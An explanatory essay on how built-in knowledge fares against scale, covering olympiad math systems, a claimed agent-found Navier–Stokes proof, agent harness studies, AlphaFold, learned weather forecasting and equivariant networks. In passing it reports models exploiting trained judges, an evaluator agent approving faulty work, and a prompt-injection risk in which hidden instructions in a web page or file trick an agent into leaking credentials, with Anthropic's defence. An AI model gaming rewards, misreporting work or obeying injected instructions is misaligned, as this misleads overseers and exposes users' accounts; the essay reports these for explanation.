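Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, combined a hand-written deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies the rules of geometry until it can derive nothing more. Many proofs then need a point or line that is not in the original figure, and the language model suggests one, replacing hand-written rules of thumb. The model was trained on 100 million computer-generated examples, without any human proofs. On 30 olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14, the engine with hand-written rules for adding points and lines solved 18, and AlphaGeometry solved 25.

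AlphaProof, from July 2024, covered other parts of mathematics. It wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. AlphaProof learned by trial and reward, much as AlphaZero did in chess, and was rewarded when the checker accepted a proof. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, it scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 IMO problems, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

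A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the students' time limit, without Lean, a translation step or a geometry engine. Google had still trained its model on selected solutions and included general advice on olympiad problems in its instructions. Harmonic's Aristotle, which used Lean and a separate geometry solver, also solved five of the six problems, so general models had matched specialised ones but not yet surpassed them. In July 2026, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% on that year's problems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 100%.

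### Search and checking in the Navier–Stokes proof

Research problems have no answer key and no time limit, so they show which parts of a system people keep when they want a result almost regardless of the resources required. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force reaches unbounded speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

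An internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents (copies of a model that can use tools and act over many steps). The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens, which split equally among 10,000 agents would be about 13 million each, or roughly a hundred novels. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

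This was search on a very large scale, although no program scored a tree of small steps. The agents pursued long lines of argument in parallel and built on each other's results. OpenAI's researchers steered them at a high level. They gave groups different versions of the question, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which took some 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The researchers also used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

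Outside information may have helped direct the search. OpenAI began it after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and even a rumour like that is useful when deciding where to spend millions of dollars. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that the company knew of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem, but OpenAI denies this.

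After the agents had found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and have it checked. Lean therefore did not guide this search as it guided AlphaProof's, but according to Quanta Magazine, the check gave mathematicians confidence that the proof is correct. Without it, experts would have had to look for gaps in a long and unfamiliar argument by hand.

The verifier has therefore been kept as a separate component, and there is a good reason not to let a model absorb it. A trained judge can make the same mistakes as the model it judges, or reward persuasive nonsense. DeepSeek used fixed rules rather than trained judges to reward answers to reasoning problems, because its models learned to exploit the judges. It names the lack of a reliable checker as the main obstacle to using the same method for tasks such as writing. Lean's checker is a comparatively small program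 that applies the same rules however clever the proof is. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask, so someone still has to read the statement.

### Do these tools vindicate hybrid systems?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus points out that leading models do better when they can run code, and that a code interpreter is a symbolic system. On this view, companies credit scale for results that depend partly on the kind of hybrid that scaling enthusiasts used to dismiss. AlphaGeometry, with its deduction engine, is an even clearer example of such a hybrid. The argument also applies to training, since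 programs that check answers by fixed rules supplied the rewards for DeepSeek-R1.

All of these facts are compatible with the bitter lesson. Sutton objected to building in knowledge of a particular task, and search is one of the two methods he recommends. Lean's checker contains the rules of logic but nothing about vortices, and it works equally well for number theory. A Python interpreter is more general still. People also no longer write the rules for when to use these tools. For o1-ioi, programmers had to specify when to generate tests and how to compare outputs, whereas o3 learned to write its own checks.

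This reply is less complete for Lean than for Python. Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a library of more than 200,000 theorems and definitions written out by volunteers. This large body of human mathematical knowledge has moved into a tool, much as facts move into a database that a language model consults.

Marcus is right that the strongest systems are hybrids in that they use symbolic tools. The evidence is a poor fit for the stronger claim that networks can't reason reliably through hard problems unless people build symbolic machinery into them, because general models have won olympiad gold in plain English. It is still unclear how much the tools contribute on problems at the level of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could test this directly by removing code execution from half of the agents and comparing how far each half gets, but it has not reported such a test.

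## Agent software built around language models

A language model by itself produces only text. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could run code and message each other only because ordinary software carried out these actions for them. Such software, called a harness, gives a model tools, memory, instructions and a workflow. Developers write most of it by hand, often following their own ideas of how a programmer or a team should work, so harnesses are a recent test of the bitter lesson.

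### One pass through a coding task

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding agent Qwen Code repairs a program that fails a test. The harness sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a command to run the test. The harness runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then asks to read the relevant files, edit one and rerun the test. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of asking for a tool.

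Because the conversation is resent with each call, the model reads far more tokens than it writes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that Qwen3.7-Max, run in a simple harness, read about 770,000 tokens per repair and wrote about 19,000.

Developers added most other parts to make up for particular weaknesses. Early models could only reply with text, so a retry loop ran their code and returned any error message with a request for a corrected version. Models tended to start coding before working out what the whole task required, so a planner first wrote a specification or task list. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, so a memory component summarised old parts of the conversation or saved notes in files. A large program doesn't fit in the window, so a retrieval component picked out passages that looked relevant. A single agent could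 lose track of a long job or approve its own bad work, so developers divided the job among several agents.

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with three agents for building whole applications. A planner turned a request of a few sentences into a specification, and a generator wrote the code one feature at a time, in "sprints". An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would, scored the work, and sent it back if any score was too low. At first the evaluator often found real faults but approved the work anyway, so its developer had to revise its instructions several times.

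An earlier version also used context resets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be running out of context, so the harness replaced it with a fresh copy and gave that copy a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became what Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* called "dead weight". When Opus 4.6 came out, the developer removed the sprints too. The developer kept the planner, because without it the generator built programs with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but it now checked the work once, at the end.

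The developer asked Opus 4.5 to write a program for making video games. Without the harness, the characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. With the full harness, the games were playable, but the run cost over 20 times as much. This was one developer's judgement of single runs, so it is better evidence of why the developer chose the harness's parts than of how much those parts help.

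### Machine-learning competitions with the same model

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the value of such parts on MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the website Kaggle. In each competition, an agent uses the data it receives to train a model that predicts new examples, and it wins a medal if it does well enough against the human entrants. Every run used one A100 graphics processor, and the main comparisons gave each system 24 hours. Except when comparing language models, they used GLM 5.2, which anyone can download.

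The first comparison tested the effect of giving the model access to the computer. In one version, the harness gave the model a description of the data and the model replied with a complete program, which it could correct only after seeing an error message. In the other, the model could open files, run commands and test its code as it went. Access had by far the largest effect in the study and helped even the small Gemma 4 31B. The final versions of DeepSeek V4 gained more from it than the preview versions, which suggests that training in tool use matters as well as size.

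Brilliantov and colleagues then chained sessions together under four search rules. The rules continued from the latest solution, continued from the best one, balanced good solutions against little-explored ones, or started afresh each time. The largest difference between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. (The percentile is the share of human entries that did worse than the agent.)

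An agent working in a single 24-hour session without any search rule won medals in 59.4% of runs on 29 competitions, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than with the four rules. The harness did little more than tell the agent to continue whenever it stopped. In a competition to identify whales from photographs of their tails, the agent chose a two-stage design within the first 17 of 80 recorded steps and spent the other 63 improving parts of it, reusing code it had already written. The model had absorbed the search rule's job of deciding what to try next. In a separate test, eight written guides to machine-learning strategy, including one on when to abandon an approach, made no significant difference.

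The next experiment tested multiple agents on 14 competitions that were neither too easy nor too hard for current models. In one version, the harness encouraged the main agent to delegate work to subagents. In the others, three agents worked in parallel on the same machine, with or without a way to message each other. The table gives the share of runs that won a medal, with 95% confidence intervals.

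| Set-up | Submission the system chose | Best submission it made |
|---|---|---|
| One plain session | 55.7% (48.2–62.9) | 60.4% (53.2–66.8) |
| With delegation | 45.2% (38.1–54.8) | 47.0% (38.1–56.0) |
| Three parallel agents | 52.4% (42.8–61.9) | 60.7% (53.6–67.3) |
| Three parallel agents with messages | 33.3% (23.8–40.5) | 53.0% (45.8–60.1) |

Brilliantov and colleagues compared results competition by competition and found that only the agents that exchanged messages did significantly worse than the plain session. The gap was 22.4 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 33.7. For delegation, the gap was 10.5 points, but the interval just included zero. The agents that exchanged messages produced a medal-winning submission in 53.0% of runs, so much of their loss came from choosing the wrong submission, possibly because each agent tests its work on a different part of the data and their scores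 aren't comparable. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar gap among independent sessions, but did not test it.

They also ran four published harnesses built for such tasks. MLEvolve, for example, builds a tree of complete programs, each written in a separate call to the model. The table shows medal rates on 30 competitions, and a dash means there was no run.

| Model | Plain session | AiScientist | Arbor | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
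|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 47.1% | 45.8% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 50.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | 20.0% | – | 22.2% | – |

None of the four significantly outperformed the plain session with the three stronger models. Arbor was 5.6 points ahead with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the interval ran from 2.2 points behind to 13.3 ahead. A hand-written search still helped Gemma, the weakest model. MLEvolve's lead in medals was also within the margin of error, but it was 10.5 percentile points ahead of the plain session, with an interval from 6.4 to 14.7.

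Brilliantov and colleagues built the plain session themselves, so they may have tuned it better than the other harnesses, although they also fixed faults in those. Tuning can change results a great deal. On ten competitions, MLEvolve won no medals with DeepSeek V4 Flash at its highest reasoning setting but won them in 25% of runs at a medium setting, because shorter reasoning left time to try more programs. The study could also have missed modest benefits because it had only three or four 24-hour runs per competition.

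### Who organises a team of agents

The management researcher Ethan Mollick (2026, *The Dot and the Swarm*) had expected people to manage AI agents much as they manage employees. He thought delegating the work and organising the group would take careful design, as building a company does. In October 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong and had himself made the mistake the bitter lesson warns against.

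OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project changed Mollick's mind. Its agents sent about 2.7 million messages, far more than a human manager could have sorted through, and decided among themselves what to pass on. Mollick sees the same thing on a small scale. When he asked OpenAI's Codex to brainstorm ideas for an article, it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents.

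OpenAI's researchers did organise some of the Navier–Stokes work, though, by steering the groups and relaying ideas between them. Nobody has reported how 10,000 agents would do without messages, or with a more elaborate structure. The example shows that a simple structure can be enough for a very strong model, but not that it is the best one.

It also seems to conflict with the harm that messages did in the Kaggle competitions, but those three agents used a weaker model, shared one graphics processor and had to choose between submissions using unreliable scores. A mathematical argument is easier to build on because another agent can check each step. Brilliantov and colleagues tested only a few simple forms of coordination and leave open how strong agents should work together.

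### Coding harnesses and stronger models

SWE-bench Verified, a common test for coding agents, contains 500 real bugs from open-source projects and checks each fix with tests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 of these tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases did not fix significantly more bugs, but they used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a small improvement, and the benchmark doesn't measure some of what developers worked on, such as security. Qwen Code's automated checks missed every drop in quality that the study describes in detail, and users who notice such drops usually blame the model.

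Changing the model has a much larger effect. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that leaves most decisions to the model, repaired 52.8% of the faults with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. Better models also gain less from elaborate harnesses on this benchmark. Hu and colleagues calculate that OpenHands, a fuller harness, scored 13.6 points higher than the minimal harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet.

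Companies' own harnesses don't reliably do better than the minimal mini-SWE-agent. On 53 tasks in *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna did best in Codex out of five harnesses, but its highest and lowest scores, 42.5% and 35.0%, differed by only three tasks out of 40. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that the best harness depends on the model. Some companies reportedly train models for use with their own harness, which could give that harness an advantage even if its design is no better.

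Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend on ProgramBench, a more open-ended benchmark in which an agent can run a finished program and must write a new one that behaves the same way, often in tens of thousands of lines of code. Only the strongest models consistently benefited from a fuller harness. The OpenCode harness raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5.

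Components were added to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find the source of the gain. Subagents designed for this kind of task, which studied the original program, compared its output with the copy's and reviewed the result, added 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek. Special tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 and 3.5 points. Subagents with general roles, such as architect or test writer, lowered both scores. Summarising long conversations lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the summaries left out details the agent needed later.

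The components improved how the agents explored. When copying the program jq, Qwen with the minimal harness ran the original 133 times, mostly to check minor details, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, Qwen ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. For another program, the components increased the runs from 3 to 45 and the share of tests passed from 62% to 75%.

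These results are good evidence that a workflow containing knowledge of the task can help a strong model. However, Hu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes and, to save money, cut the limit from 1,000 steps to 300. Both restrictions probably make outside guidance more valuable. Hu and colleagues also suggest that models need less help with repairs partly because companies have trained them on such tasks. If so, training on tasks like those in ProgramBench might make these subagents unnecessary too.

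### Retrieval and memory

Many retrieval components use a vector index, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) reports that most commercial coding assistants instead let the model search for keywords with a command such as grep, read the matches, and search again.

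*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared the two methods on 116 questions about long conversations. Keyword search was generally more accurate, although the scores also depended strongly on the harness. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) cites a similar result for code, where agents that explored a program were better than classical retrieval at finding the lines relevant to a repair. The model has therefore absorbed much of the work of deciding what to look up.

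A separate retriever can still save effort, because a keyword search doesn't directly show, for example, which functions call each other. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to find relevant code. Adding it to OpenHands raised the share of faults repaired by 1.2 percentage points, and successful repairs took 15% fewer rounds and 19% fewer tokens. Of two less precise retrievers, one made no difference and the other made the agent worse. CodeGrep is a trained model, so this result supports a separate retrieval step but not hand-written search rules.

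Longer context windows have reduced the need for memory components in some tasks. When Brilliantov and colleagues cut GLM 5.2's window from a million tokens to 64,000, the harness had to summarise the conversation about nine times per run, discarding roughly three quarters of it each time. The medal rate on ten competitions fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

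Memory is more useful when an agent has to act on something it saw much earlier. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second agent kept a record of the work and reminded the first of relevant details, which improved results in all three areas of a customer-service benchmark. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to navigate an environment during long tasks. Removing any of four parts of the memory, including stored images, lowered the scores even with GPT-6 Astra.

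Hand-written rules about what to remember can matter more than the memory itself. Removing memory from the system in *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) lowered its average score from 83.1 to 77.3, while using a generic procedure instead of task-specific rules to update its records lowered it to 73.4. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that such figures apply only to the configuration tested, as with Stockfish's search rules.

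### Building for today's model

A company selling a product has to use the models available now, so a component that takes a week to write can pay for itself even if the next model makes it useless. Anthropic found its evaluator worth the cost for tasks just beyond what the model could do reliably alone, and a waste of money for easier ones. As models improve, they can do more tasks without the evaluator, but customers may also bring harder ones.

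A harness can also save money without improving the results. The plain session in the Kaggle competitions kept resending one long conversation, so it used about $12.12 of GLM 5.2 per run, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. The saving hardly mattered there because renting the graphics processor for 24 hours cost $24 to $85, but it would matter in a product that didn't need one.

Developers risk keeping a component for too long. In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, the programmer Stanislav Zmiev (2026) lists workflows that became or stayed popular after the best models had stopped needing them. For example, he thinks GPT-5.4 made separate planning modes unnecessary by keeping track of long task lists itself. This is one practitioner's opinion, and he accepts that many of these workflows still help small models run on people's own computers.

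Outdated components can make an agent perform worse as well as add cost. When Brilliantov and colleagues sent the agent automatic reminders of elapsed time, the medal rate fell from 59.4% to 48.9%. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to keep asking what their harness can stop doing.

### Connecting the model to the world

Planners, retry loops and search rules compensate for things a model does badly, so better training can make them unnecessary. Other parts give the model access to things it needs however well it plans, such as a computer to run programs or a connection to a company's files. In the Kaggle competitions, a tool that reported the remaining time and the state of the hardware was one of the few additions that helped. When Brilliantov and colleagues removed it along with the tools for running jobs in the background, the medal rate fell from 59.4% to 50.6%, while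 removing only the job tools did no harm.

Many components do some work that the model may take over and some that other software must still do. A memory system, for example, stores records and decides which of them the model sees. The model may take over that decision, but the records still have to be stored somewhere. Anthropic separated storage from selection in Managed Agents, a service for running long tasks. The service keeps a complete log of each session outside the model's context window, and the harness can fetch any part of it. Anthropic chose this design because it can't predict how future models will need their context arranged. The log also lets a new copy of the harness resume the work after a crash.

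The tools have a similarly general interface. The harness sends a tool's name and an input, and gets text back, whether the tool is a sandbox, a phone or a customer's own system. More specialised connections may not last as long. Zmiev reports that GPT-5.6 Sol can use most ordinary websites well enough that purpose-built connectors for them are optional.

Limits on what an agent may do are one part of the harness that becomes more important as models improve. In an early version of Managed Agents, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same sandbox that held the passwords and access tokens for users' accounts. An attacker could trick the model into revealing these credentials by hiding instructions in a web page or file. Giving each token narrow permissions would have reduced the danger, but Anthropic points out that this relies on assumptions about what Claude can't do with a limited token.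 Anthropic instead moved the tokens out of the sandbox. A separate program now uses them on the agent's behalf, and they never reach the model or the harness.

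## Scientific and tabular data: physics, symmetry and specialised models

Language models learn from trillions of words, but many scientific datasets are far smaller, because each example comes from an experiment that can take months. Scientists may also know part of the answer exactly, for instance from a law of physics. Built-in knowledge should be most useful under these conditions, so scientific problems are a harder test of the bitter lesson than chess or translation.

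### What AlphaFold 2 built in

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. By 2021, biologists had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins by experiment, but they knew the sequences of billions. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. In CASP14, a 2020 contest that used unpublished structures, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's error was 2.8 ångströms.

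*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses biology and geometry. AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. Positions that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other.

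The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, describing how the two lie relative to each other. These entries have to be consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart. The designers therefore made the network update each entry using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. A final part, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and its design guarantees that rotating the whole protein doesn't change the predicted shape.

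AlphaFold only partly supports the bitter lesson, although Nottingham writes that compute and scale "obliterated forty years of structural bioinformatics craftsmanship". AlphaFold 2 did learn much of what earlier researchers had written into formulas for the energy of a folded protein. For example, it places hydrogen bonds well without a hand-written rule for scoring them. But Jumper and colleagues credit their physical and geometric assumptions with letting the network learn far more efficiently from limited data. AlphaFold 2 also still uses a hand-written energy formula at the end to remove physically impossible bonds, though this does not make the prediction more accurate.

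Accuracy depends heavily on the related sequences, dropping substantially when the system finds fewer than about 30 of them and improving little beyond about 100. When Jumper and colleagues removed one large sequence database from the search, the average score fell by 0.4 points out of 100. Removing a different one lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Each database could mostly make up for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that neither was important.

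### What AlphaFold 3 dropped

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2's structure module relied on the standard shapes of amino acids, so extending it to arbitrary molecules would have required many special cases. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the module with diffusion, a method best known from image generators. In training, they add random noise to the known positions of atoms, and the network learns to recover them. To make a prediction, the system starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

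The new module has no built-in treatment of rotation, no angles specific to amino acids and no penalties for impossible bonds, but AlphaFold 3 still predicts single proteins more accurately than a late version of AlphaFold 2. A 2024 review, *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology*, remarks that the module drops almost everything people had believed made AlphaFold 2 successful. DeepMind already had reason to doubt that belief, because removing most of the old module's complexity had reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly.

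Other built-in parts stayed, including the table of pairs, which still goes through 48 rounds of processing, much as before. DeepMind cut the processing of related sequences to four simple rounds, but when few related sequences exist, accuracy still falls about as much as it used to. The model therefore still needs the information in those sequences but can extract it with simpler processing.

Diffusion also made the network tend to generate plausible shapes for stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind corrected this by adding to the training data AlphaFold 2's predictions, which showed such stretches as long loose loops. AlphaFold 3's training data therefore supplied some of what AlphaFold 2's design had contributed. The structure module itself counts as replaced, because its successor depended on a new method and not just a larger network.

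### How far a plain Transformer gets

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed much more. The network, developed at Apple, uses ordinary Transformer blocks and a method closely related to diffusion. It has no table of pairs, no triangle operations and no built-in rotational symmetry, and it doesn't search for related sequences. It learns to handle rotation from randomly rotated copies of the training structures.

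The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how closely the overall shape of a prediction matches the real one, with 1 being a perfect score. CAMEO22 is the easier of the two test sets. ESMFold, an earlier system from Meta, also works without related sequences but keeps the table of pairs.

| System | Searches for related sequences | Table of pairs | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
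| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold performs about as well as ESMFold, which suggests that a general network does not need the table of pairs. But SimpleFold still depended on AlphaFold. Its largest model was trained on about 8.7 million structures, of which only some 160,000 came from experiments. Nearly all the rest were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, so the triangles helped to produce SimpleFold's training data, much as Stockfish's old formula helped to train its first neural network. SimpleFold also uses a description of each sequence from a separate protein language model, which was trained to predict hidden amino acids in a huge number of sequences and so absorbed some of what a search for related sequences would find.

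On CASP14, the largest SimpleFold still scores 0.125 below AlphaFold 2. Between 360 million and 3 billion weights, each doubling in size added about 0.015, even though the largest version also had more training data. At that rate, closing the gap would take about eight more doublings, or a network roughly 300 times as large. Wang and colleagues attribute AlphaFold 2's strength on CASP14 partly to its use of known structures of related proteins as templates, and partly to training that aims at a single answer instead of a range of possible shapes. The gap therefore reflects more than the value of related sequences, but looking them up is still the safer choice for a difficult protein that has relatives.

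### How learned models entered weather forecasting

A physics-based weather forecast starts with observations from satellites, ground stations, ships, balloons and aircraft. A program combines these with the previous forecast to estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere, a step called data assimilation (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*). Another program, the solver, divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how conditions in each cell change over a short time. It repeats this until it reaches the date of the forecast, up to about 15 days ahead. Statistical corrections and more detailed regional models then turn the result into local forecasts.

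For well over a century, scientists have known the equations that govern the atmosphere, but computers can solve them only approximately, by dividing the atmosphere into grid cells. A cloud may be smaller than a cell, so programmers write simplified rules for its effects. Smaller cells reduce the errors from these approximations but require far more computation, which is one reason forecast quality has closely followed computing power.

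Learned models took over the solver's job first. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, began regular operation of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) on 25 February 2025. According to ECMWF, AIFS was the first global learned model that an international centre ran operationally, and it produces a 15-day forecast in minutes. On 1 July, ECMWF added a second version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reports that this version outperforms physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%.

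The physics model still runs alongside the learned one. Its grid spacing is 9 km, compared with about 31 km for the learned model. Lang and Magnusson note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that early learned models also produced maps that were too smooth and lacked small features. This smoothing results from training a model to minimise its average error. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the single forecast with the smallest average error is a weak storm spread over both routes, even though the real storm will take only one.

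### Why the forecasts still start from physics

Every six hours, AIFS receives an estimate of the current weather rather than producing its own. This estimate, according to ECMWF, combines a previous short forecast with about 60 million observations. The latest version of the 51-forecast system, which ECMWF evaluated on the weather of January to March 2026, still starts from the physics model's initial conditions and was trained without observations, according to its documentation.

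The training data come from physics as well. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that learned forecasting models mostly depend on the physics model's estimates of current weather and on ERA5, a reanalysis. ECMWF makes a reanalysis by running a physics model and data assimilation over decades of old observations to produce a complete and consistent record of past weather. Learned models therefore get the solver's physics through their training data, while data assimilation is retained as a component. ECMWF is still improving both kinds of system. In AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS to go live*, ECMWF's director-general announces a stronger physics-based model and a new AIFS.

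Data assimilation is harder to learn than what the solver does, because raw observations are patchy and indirect. A satellite measures radiation from the atmosphere, not the temperature at a given height. Many instruments have also operated for only a few years, so there is little training data. The previous forecast helps fill the gaps by carrying information from earlier observations into places without current measurements.

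Allen and colleagues built Aardvark Weather to work without a physics model at forecast time. One network turns raw observations into an estimate of the current weather, another advances it a day at a time, and a third produces forecasts for individual weather stations. Aardvark uses only about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. It makes a full forecast in about one second on four GPUs, while ECMWF's physics-based system needs about 1,000 node-hours on a supercomputer.

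In tests on 2018 weather, Aardvark's global forecasts matched or beat those of the main American physics-based model for most variables and lead times. For most variables, they approached the accuracy of ECMWF's model. Aardvark did relatively badly at high altitudes and in the first days of a forecast, where an accurate starting estimate matters most. Its local temperature forecasts for the United States were about as accurate as the official ones, which human forecasters prepare from more than 30 models. In West Africa, its local temperature forecasts were better than ECMWF's, even when ECMWF's were statistically corrected for each station.

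Another advantage is that all three parts are networks, so Allen and colleagues could train them together for one purpose. This lowered the error of next-day temperature forecasts by 6% in Europe and West Africa and by 3% in the United States. For comparison, the latest upgrade of ECMWF's physics model improved surface forecasts by 2–6% and took a large team more than a year.

Aardvark still depended on physics in training, because the network that estimates the current weather learned to reproduce ERA5. Allen and colleagues also used ERA5 to judge the global forecasts. They did this on a coarse grid, with cells of 1.5 degrees (about 170 km at the equator), so the results don't show how well Aardvark captures small-scale weather. They showed that a trained forecaster can run without data assimilation, but not that it could have been trained without it.

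### Symmetry as compute grows

Models of proteins and weather combine many kinds of knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much any one assumption helps. Symmetry is easier to test on its own. Suppose a network predicts that a force pulls one atom of a molecule to the right. If the molecule is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, the predicted force should have the same strength but point straight up. An equivariant network guarantees this for every rotation. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is the molecule, g the rotation and f the network. An ordinary network has to learn this relationship from examples.

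In the experiments on colliding objects, Brehmer and colleagues gave an ordinary Transformer and an equivariant one between 10^16 and 10^19 arithmetic operations. The fitted scaling laws predict an error of 1.03 × C^-0.268 for the ordinary Transformer and 0.14 × C^-0.236 for the equivariant one, where C is compute. The equivariant Transformer had roughly half the error across this range. According to its scaling law, the ordinary Transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error.

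If extrapolated, the two curves cross at around 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study. That figure is unreliable because the exponents are so close that the measurements are equally consistent with curves that never meet, or with an advantage that slowly grows.

Counting operations also overstates the equivariant network's advantage, because that network runs less efficiently on current chips. Two networks with the same nominal compute sometimes differed tenfold in training time, which could cancel most of a 13-fold advantage. Both networks also used human knowledge, in the form of a hand-written step that kept each object rigid. In early tests, this step improved the results substantially.

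The stronger evidence comes from *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, by Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces between their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Network | What its design builds in | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
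|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No rotational symmetry | -0.142 | 132-fold |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | -0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | -0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | Finer geometric patterns that turn with the molecule | -0.403 | 5.6-fold |

Here the advantage of symmetry grows with compute, whether Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measure compute in operations or in hours on a graphics processor. The result in hours answers the objection about chips. The four designs differ in more than symmetry, but the exponent also improved when the researchers let a single design, eSEN, represent finer geometric patterns.

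Training the ordinary network to respect the symmetry worked less well than building the symmetry in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh penalised the network whenever its predictions failed to rotate with the molecule. This took six times as much compute per training example and left the scaling exponent for compute unchanged. Adding rotated copies of the data prevented overfitting when examples were scarce, but the network again fell further and further behind eSEN.

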